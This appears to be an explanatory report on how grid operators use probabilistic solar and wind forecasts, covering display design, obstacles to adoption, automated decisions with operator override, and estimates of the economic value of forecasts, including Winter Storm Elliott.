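Knowing the probability helps people judge whether a forecast has really failed. If an operator acts whenever the risk is 15%, there is a 20% chance that the next ten alarms will all be false, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. Someone who knows the stated risk can recognise this as bad luck, whereas ten wrong warnings from a point forecast look like incompetence. But if shortages keep occurring on days with a stated risk of 2%, the operator should stop trusting that number until the forecaster has corrected it.

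The road-salting sessions lasted less than 90 minutes and the flood game lasted 15, so these experiments can't show whether control room operators would still trust their forecasts after a season of false alarms.

### How uncertainty reaches the control room

SolarView, a display developed in the SUMMER-GO project, shows solar forecasts for single plants or a whole region. It plots the probabilistic forecast alongside the output expected under a clear sky, so an operator can see how much clouds may reduce output and how uncertain that reduction is. The forecast has five-minute steps for the first two hours and hourly steps up to a day ahead. A map shows where the plants are in relation to the transmission lines, and operators can set their own thresholds for alerts.

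Jascourt and colleagues changed the display considerably after online sessions with ERCOT's operators and a one-month trial by its planning staff. The trial improved the interface, but they do not report measuring whether operators made better decisions with it. An operator may find a display clear and useful but still start the same plants as before.

Displays like this usually show percentile bands, which are easy to misread when a decision covers several hours. Players in the wind game had to judge whether a shutdown would occur at any time in the forecast period, but the bands showed separate percentiles for each hour. If each of two hours has a 20% chance of a shutdown, the chance of at least one shutdown is 20% if the shutdowns always occur together and 36% if they are independent. Only the 36% chance exceeds the players' threshold of one third, but the bands would look the same in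 both cases.

Bands can also hide sudden changes. Suppose five ensemble members each show solar output falling from 80 to 40 MW within an hour, but each in a different hour. The ensemble mean falls by only 8 MW in each of those hours, although every member contains a 40 MW drop. In *Spreads and Gradient Spreads*, a presentation from a forecasting company, Kahnert (2024) proposes a separate chart for the range of hourly changes, which would show the possible 40 MW drop. Operators could use this chart to decide when to have plants that can respond quickly ready.

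Kahnert also recommends showing the highest and lowest results from several weather models instead of percentiles based on past errors. This range changes with the day's weather but has no stated probability, so an operator can't compare it with a threshold. In one of Kahnert's examples, a storm over the Great Plains, the lowest model result was more accurate than the 20th percentile. This is weak evidence because a lower forecast will always look better on a day chosen because output was unexpectedly low. A calibrated ensemble can provide percentiles that also change with the weather.

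### What a label leaves out

The simplest display is a label, such as the low, medium or high uncertainty rating that determines how much reserve MISO buys. A label doesn't show how the uncertainty is distributed. Suppose a grid operator labels uncertainty as high when the standard deviation of its net load error reaches 300 MW. On one day, there is a 10% chance that net load will be 900 MW above the forecast and a 90% chance that it will be 100 MW below. On another, there is a 10% chance that it will be 900 MW below and a 90% chance that it will be 100 MW above. The standard deviation is 300 MW on both days, so both are labeled high. But to cover the 95th percentile, the operator needs 900 MW of upward reserve on the first day and only 100 MW on the second.

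A label can also hide the cause, which affects the response. An uncertain wind forecast may improve by the evening, while a gas shortage may not. Campbell notes that MISO's current model gives operators little information about what contributes to the total. MISO is developing separate models for the components, partly to build trust in the label.

Operators still have good reasons to want labels. They have little time, and a label can trigger a written procedure that every shift follows. LeClerc quotes a US Army general who told meteorologists that his engineers needed "less data and more decision-level information". A label also works better inside one organisation than in a public forecast, because the people who set its threshold can know the costs of the decision.

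The experimental evidence on giving people recommendations is mixed. In the 2011 abstract, recommendations alone were no better than a point forecast, and adding them to uncertainty estimates did not help further. Joslyn and LeClerc's 2012 paper instead reports that the combination worked best. In both versions, people did badly with recommendations alone, which suggests showing the probability next to the recommendation.

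### Why adoption is slow

Accounts differ on how far the energy industry has moved from single forecasts to probabilities. Finney said in 2022 that ensembles were so common in the sector that many people couldn't remember working without them. In Finney's account, companies relied on single forecasts in 2000, routinely used the ensemble mean by 2010 and have used probabilities since. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2024) reports that power-sector decisions still rest mainly on single forecasts. Finney has worked largely in trading, where an analyst can study an ensemble in the morning and then choose a position. A grid operator, by contrast, has to put a forecast into software that schedules hundreds of plants.

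Energy management software is a large obstacle to using probabilistic forecasts. Möhrlen and colleagues write that these systems cannot work with such forecasts because their designers built every process around a single value. Operating procedures often have the same limitation. If an operator must start a plant when forecast demand exceeds available capacity, an operator who has a distribution of demand must still choose which quantile to compare with capacity.

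Blame probably matters too, although none of the games made players answer to a manager. A supplier with cheap backup saves money overall by following the cost-loss rule, but a manager who reviews each decision afterwards may find that most of the backup starts weren't needed. The accounts show what those starts cost but not the losses they avoided. An operator who follows the single forecast can blame the forecaster for a shortage, but one who departs from it has to defend that choice. Managers could reduce this problem by agreeing on the threshold in advance and judging operators by whether they followed it.

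The benefits are also hard to see. Bessa points out that using forecast uncertainty doesn't necessarily raise total profit, the measure companies usually look at. Even when it does, a company may not notice, as the road-salting profits show. Like Finney, DLR finds that companies rarely publish their results, so others can't easily learn from their trials.

### Should software make the decision?

A company can avoid many of these human problems by letting software apply the threshold. Software treats a 5% risk the same way on every shift, even the day after a flood. LeClerc describes a 1954 review in which the psychologist Paul Meehl found that statistical formulas predicted better than clinical psychologists did. Automation suits decisions that recur often and have well-known costs, such as correcting a wind farm's sales during the day. It can also catch bad data quickly. MISO's software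 switches to another supplier's wind or solar forecast when the first is missing, unstable or poor, which has sometimes avoided about 350 MW of error in the wind forecast.

But software applies the rule only to the information it has. In the 2024 trading competition, the wind farm's output was reduced by a cable fault and negative prices, which no weather ensemble could show. An operator may hear about such a problem before it appears in the data. An operator can also recognise when the assumed cost of a shortage is wrong, for example because a neighbouring grid has just lost the plant that would normally help cover it.

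People who supervise software need to understand its decisions, but making those decisions easier to understand can reduce earnings. Bessa describes a test on four French wind turbines that replaced the usual quantile offer with formulas a trader could read. A single formula earned 7.1% less than the quantile offer, a loss almost as large as the 7.2% gain from perfect foresight. Using separate formulas for low, medium and high wind reduced the loss to 2.1%. But the quantile rule isn't hard to explain, so a company can keep it and show traders the forecast distribution and the two imbalance costs behind each offer.

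For routine decisions, it seems best to let the software act by default and allow operators to overrule it if they record a reason. The company can then check whether overruling the software helps. It should compare the expected costs of both choices, using the probabilities and any other information available at the time, because a season of actual costs may reflect little more than luck.

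## How large are the savings, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The savings are small on ordinary days. At 667 American solar plants, errors in a free public weather forecast cost the owners a dollar or less per megawatt-hour (MWh) in most years, and the owners could have recovered only part of that by knowing the forecast's uncertainty. Extreme days can be far more expensive, but few studies include one.

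### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The cost of forecast errors is what a user would save with perfect foresight. The value of a more accurate forecast is what the user saves when the errors shrink. The value of knowing the uncertainty is what the user saves by learning which days are less predictable, with the central forecast unchanged. A fair estimate of this last value assumes the user already makes good use of the forecast's past errors.

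The earlier solar plant example shows how much these can differ. The plant's errors are four times as large under broken cloud as on settled days. At first, its operator offers a quantile based on the plant's past errors from all days.

| What the plant gains | Average imbalance cost (dollars per hour) | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 86 | – |
| Knowledge of each day's uncertainty | 79 | 7 |
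| A forecast with errors 20% smaller every day | 69 | 17 |
| A perfect forecast | 0 | 86 |

Errors cost this plant 86 dollars an hour, but an ensemble that identified every cloudy day would recover only 7 of them.

For a given decision, the other two values cannot exceed the saving from perfect foresight, because no forecast can lead to better decisions than knowing the outcome. This limit applies only to that decision, so even if forecast errors cost a solar plant little when it sells its power, the grid operator might still save a lot by knowing how much reserve to buy. The foresight also has to cover everything that affects the decision. In the 2024 trading competition, perfect knowledge of output was worth far less than perfect knowledge of both output and prices.

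### What errors cost American solar plants

The broadest estimate of the cost of errors comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Wang, Millstein and colleagues (2022), in *The cost of day-ahead solar forecasting errors in the United States*, studied 667 plants in five market regions from 2012 to 2019. They assumed that each plant sold its forecast output at the day-ahead price $\pi_D$ and settled the difference at the real-time price $\pi_S$. If the plant sold $q$ and delivered $y$ in each hour, its errors cost

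$$\frac{\sum(\pi_S-\pi_D)(q-y)}{\sum y}$$

per MWh generated. A plant that sells 100 MWh and delivers 90 has to buy back 10. If the day-ahead price was 40 dollars and the real-time price is 55, the mistake costs 150 dollars. If the real-time price is 30, the plant gains 100.

Errors in solar forecasts based on a public American weather model cost an average of $0.30 to $1.50 per MWh, depending on the year, and exceeded $1 only in 2016. Berkeley Lab's *What is the Cost of Errors in Solar Power Forecasts?* (2022) compares this with wholesale prices of roughly $20 to $40 per MWh, so a cost of $1 is 2.5% to 5% of the price.

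Wang and colleagues also tested a persistence forecast, which assumes that tomorrow's output will repeat today's. Its typical error, as a share of maximum output, was only about 3 percentage points larger than the weather forecast's, but its errors cost around 50% more. Even so, replacing it with the weather forecast would have saved well under a dollar per MWh in a typical year. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Luoma and colleagues, which found that a weather forecast provided 96% of the benefit of perfect foresight at 63 Californian sites.

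From 2017 to 2019, solar forecast errors cost about $1 per MWh in California and New England and about nothing in the other three regions. In some regions and years, errors raised the plants' revenue. That can happen when there is too little solar power to influence prices, because the price is then as likely to move in the plant's favour as against it. Prices also move for other reasons, such as power plant failures and transmission faults. On Californian afternoons in 2019, solar forecast errors explained only 3% of the variation in the gap between real-time and day-ahead prices.

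This gap mattered more to the plants than their errors did. Depending on the year, plants that used the weather forecast to sell a day ahead earned between $0.50 less and $5.20 more per MWh than they would have by selling everything in real time.

The study does not estimate what uncertainty information is worth. These markets settle deviations at a single price, so a small producer can maximise its expected revenue without that information.

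The calculation also uses only energy prices, so it leaves out the cost of reserve. An operator that distrusts its solar forecasts may buy plenty of reserve, which keeps real-time prices stable. Forecast errors then appear to cost little, even though customers have paid for the extra reserve. Wang and colleagues also left out payments for long-term capacity, fees for missed forecasts, price changes within the hour, and errors in forecasts made during the day.

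Wang and colleagues removed bias by scaling the weather forecasts so that each month's total matched the plant's recorded output. No owner could have known that output in advance, so the scaling probably makes the forecast errors look smaller than they were. The national average also mostly reflects California, which had 77% of the capacity studied.

### Other users and grids with more solar power

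Gandhi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed estimates for electricity markets, grid operation and household bills in *The value of solar forecasts and the cost of their errors*. They conclude that the value of forecasts and the cost of errors are both "considerable" compared with the levelised cost of solar power (its average cost per MWh over a plant's lifetime). Most of the studies they found cover the transmission grid, so there is less evidence for households and local networks.

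Household estimates can be much higher than a dollar per MWh. In a 2016 study described in a presentation published by ESIG, Moshövel and colleagues studied a German home with solar panels, a battery and a limit on how much power it could send to the grid. A forecast helps such a home leave room in the battery for the midday solar peak. Using a forecast saved up to 2 euros per MWh when the limit was 70% of the panels' rated power, and up to 13 euros per MWh when it was 43.5%.

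In whole-grid simulations reported by the California Energy Commission, making day-ahead solar forecasts 20% more accurate cut fuel and start-up costs by 0.06% to 3%, depending on the test system.

The most recent estimate is for a grid with far more solar power than any Wang and colleagues studied. *Getting brighter* (2026) models the south-eastern United States with 34% to 36% of its electricity from solar and 43 GW of storage, equal to a third of peak demand. Better day-ahead solar forecasts saved $87 million a year and reduced the reserve needed for forecast errors by 30%.

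| Use | What the estimate measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selling power, 667 US plants | Cost of errors | $0.30–1.50 per MWh of solar output |
| Selling power, one Spanish plant in 2010 | Best forecast tested instead of persistence | €1.20 per MWh of solar output |
| German household with a battery | A forecast instead of none | Up to €2–13 per MWh |
| Simulated grids | A forecast 20% more accurate | 0.06–3% of fuel and start-up costs |
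| South-eastern US with about 35% solar | A more accurate forecast | $0.13 per MWh of demand |

The last figure looks smaller than the others partly because the saving is divided by all electricity demand. Per MWh of solar output, the saving is about $0.37. None of the five estimates isolates the value of knowing the uncertainty. The studies that come closest, such as the Electric Power Research Institute's tests against reserves that already varied with the forecast, mostly found savings that were a small share of total costs.

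### How the method changes the answer

The choice of baseline can change the reported saving more than the quality of the ensemble does. On the hypothetical grid with broken cloud on 10 days out of 40, setting reserve from the day's spread cuts the average amount by 56% compared with always holding enough for broken cloud. The cut is 33% compared with using all recent errors, and 14% compared with using errors from days with a similar point forecast. A study could truthfully report any of these figures as the saving from the same ensemble. Published savings measured against a fixed reserve, or against a histogram of errors pooled across all weather, are therefore a poor guide to what an operator with a good point forecast would gain.

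The benefits found in simulations are also hard to find in the records of real grids. The California Energy Commission reports simulated savings, but it also reports that operating data showed no simple correlation between solar forecast errors and measures of grid performance. The errors may still have been expensive, since reserve can absorb them before they affect those measures, but the data don't confirm the simulated savings. Earlier tests had favoured the reserve method that California adopted in 2023, but it did no better than the old one in live use.

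Many large totals come from scaling up a small study. Barosh (2025), in *By the Numbers*, cites research on two 100 MW hydroelectric plants for which forecasts were worth $0.9 million to $1.2 million a year each. Extending that to every American hydroelectric dam above 100 MW gives at least $88 million a year. This assumes that the other dams have similar rivers, reservoirs and markets. Results from small test grids are also hard to scale up, because these grids often have fewer plants that can respond to an error than a real grid. The Californian ramping study's estimate of over $100 million a year has the same weakness.

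Most trading studies use past prices and assume that better forecasts would not have changed them. This is reasonable when one plant improves its forecasts, but not when all the solar plants in a region do. In Wang and colleagues' Californian data, the real-time price rose by about $20 per MWh relative to the day-ahead price when solar output was 1,000 MWh below its forecast. This price gap would shrink as forecasts improved, so avoiding the last few MWh of the shortfall would save almost nothing. Multiplying $20 by 1,000 MWh, which gives $20,000, would therefore overstate the saving from avoiding the whole shortfall.

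Part of that $20,000 is also another company's income. Suppose the price gap grows steadily with the shortfall because each extra MWh comes from a slightly more expensive plant. The first MWh costs hardly more to generate than the day-ahead price and the last costs $20 more, so the average extra cost is $10. The replacement plants spend an extra $10,000 and keep the other $10,000 as profit, so the grid as a whole loses only half of what solar owners lose.

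Profits from trading alone can differ even more from savings for the grid. A trader who sells 100 MWh at $40 per MWh and buys it back at $35 earns $500, while the buyer pays $500 more than if it had waited. The trade reduces total costs only if it results in a cheaper schedule for power plants. If a study reports that an ensemble raised a trader's profit, the increase measures the trader's benefit but may greatly overstate the benefit to electricity customers.

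The published record is also incomplete. Visser and colleagues point out that researchers rarely test new solar forecasting models in operation, and usually judge them by technical error measures rather than economic value. Companies do run such tests, but Finney notes that little of the work appears in journals. It isn't clear which way this biases the evidence, because traders have good reason to keep profitable methods secret and companies that sell forecasts have good reason to publish only their successes.

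### Why a normal year can be misleading

Suppose a storm that costs $500 million strikes in one year out of ten on average, and uncertainty information would halve that cost. For this storm alone, the information is worth an average of $25 million a year. A simulation of one year has a 90% chance of including no such storm and showing no benefit, and a 10% chance of showing a benefit of $250 million. Even ten years of data would have a 35% chance of including no such storm.

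Extreme days can also fall outside the forecast range, as the cloudy day in March did in the Texas simulation. If researchers choose the "actual" weather from among the ensemble's own scenarios, their simulation can't include such a failure, so it overstates how well the ensemble protects the grid. Leaving out an extreme day understates that protection if the ensemble would have given a useful warning. A study of ordinary days can therefore be wrong in either direction, and the error is hard to detect because rare risks are difficult to check with only a few seasons of records.

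### Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to much of the central and eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. The official account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The National Weather Service had warned of much colder weather than normal as early as 14 December, so the cold itself was expected.

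The inquiry examined 64 forecasts of peak demand that eight grid operators made one to four days ahead for 23 and 24 December, and only eight were too high. The average error was 11.25% for the first day and 8.51% for the second, whereas many operators aim for 3% or less. According to S&P Global (2023), the central US operator MISO underestimated its peak on 23 December by 5.5% even a day ahead, and had no record of a December day with similar temperatures.

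Some operators later reran their demand models with the temperatures that had actually occurred, and the forecasts were still wrong, so even a weather ensemble that included the right temperatures would not have been enough. The operators also needed to allow for uncertainty in how demand responds to such cold. Many homes have heat pumps that switch to electric resistance heating in severe cold, and their hourly demand at −23°C can be four times as high as at freezing. Most of the operators had trained their models on only three years of data. The models also predicted that the holiday would reduce demand, but the cold outweighed that effect.

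Power plants failed at the same time. At the worst moment, unplanned failures had removed 90,500 MW of capacity, or 13% of what the eastern US grid had expected to have that winter. Operators in the south-east had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in total, at different times, which was the largest deliberate cut in the eastern grid's history. FERC and NERC concluded that accurate demand forecasts alone could not have made up for so many failures, so it would be wrong to blame poor forecasts for all the damage.

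Treating these events as independent can understate the risk that they happen together. Suppose an operator assigns a 5% chance each to very high demand, mass plant failures and neighbours having no power to spare. If the three are independent, they will coincide about once in 8,000 cases. If the same cold causes all of them, the chance could be as high as one in 20. During Elliott, most neighbouring operators were short of power at once, and some that had counted on imports had to cut off customers.

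Two operators that added a margin for possible error to their demand forecasts had the lowest average errors for 24 December, which is some evidence that allowing for uncertainty helped. But adding a margin doesn't require an ensemble, and a margin that looks good during a record cold spell may be wasteful in a normal week.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, used a more elaborate method. Its uncertainty team sorts past errors in forecasts of demand, wind and plant availability by the weather in which they occurred, and uses these errors to estimate the risk for each hour of the next seven days. On the team's advice, SPP began committing plants with long start-up times on 21 December. It did not have to cut off customers, even though S&P Global reports a 9% error in its peak demand forecasts. But SPP also had strong winds at the start of the storm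 and lay west of the worst-affected area, so its better result doesn't prove that the method worked.

FERC and NERC recommend that operators consider adopting such multi-day risk assessments before extreme cold. The recommendation is sensible even without proof of how much the assessments save, because an operator needs days of warning to secure gas or start a plant that rarely runs.

### Will uncertainty information become more valuable?

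If prices respond to forecast errors, those errors should cost more as solar capacity grows. In the Californian data, the price gap grew by about 2 cents for each MWh of solar shortfall. If the same relationship applies to surpluses, an error of $\varepsilon$ MWh costs solar owners $0.02\,\varepsilon^2$ dollars. Suppose solar output averages 5,000 MWh in an hour and its errors have a standard deviation of 500 MWh. The average cost is then $5,000 an hour, or $1 per MWh of solar power. If capacity doubles and the new farms lie under the same clouds, the errors double and the cost rises to $20,000 an hour, or $2 per MWh.

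This is only an illustration, because the relationship was weak and actual costs have not simply risen with solar's share of electricity. Solar supplied about 19% of California's electricity in 2019 and only 4% of New England's, yet forecast errors cost about the same in both. Wang and colleagues suggest that California may have benefited from trading with its neighbours in a shared western market, but they did not test this.

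Storage may explain why *Getting brighter* found savings no higher than earlier studies did at lower solar shares. A battery with spare charge can cover a shortfall without any plant starting up. The modelled grid could also plan a day ahead to curtail solar power. On a sunny day with more solar power than the grid can use, a small forecast error changes only how much of it is wasted. But a real grid may add solar farms faster than batteries, and would then benefit more from better forecasts than the model suggests.

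Trading closer to delivery also lowers the value of a day-ahead distribution. If the solar plant in the first example could correct its offer at no cost later, when its forecast errors were half as large, knowing the day's uncertainty would save it half as much. Later trading would help less on a day when every solar farm learned of the same cloud at once, because they would all be trying to buy the same replacement power.

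Larger markets reduce the cost of forecast errors that are independent across regions. Four equal regions with unrelated errors have a combined error twice as large as one region's, so together they need half the reserve they would need separately. *Getting brighter* also found that regional coordination and better solar forecasts make each other more valuable, while flexible gas plants are a substitute for better forecasts.

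All these sources of flexibility work best against small or local errors. A battery can cover a badly forecast afternoon but may be empty by the third day of unexpected cloud, and a neighbouring grid under the same cloud has little power to sell. As grids become more flexible, the value of knowing the forecast uncertainty may therefore come increasingly from handling large, infrequent errors. *Getting brighter* identifies holding smaller reserves against such errors as a potentially important benefit of better solar forecasts.
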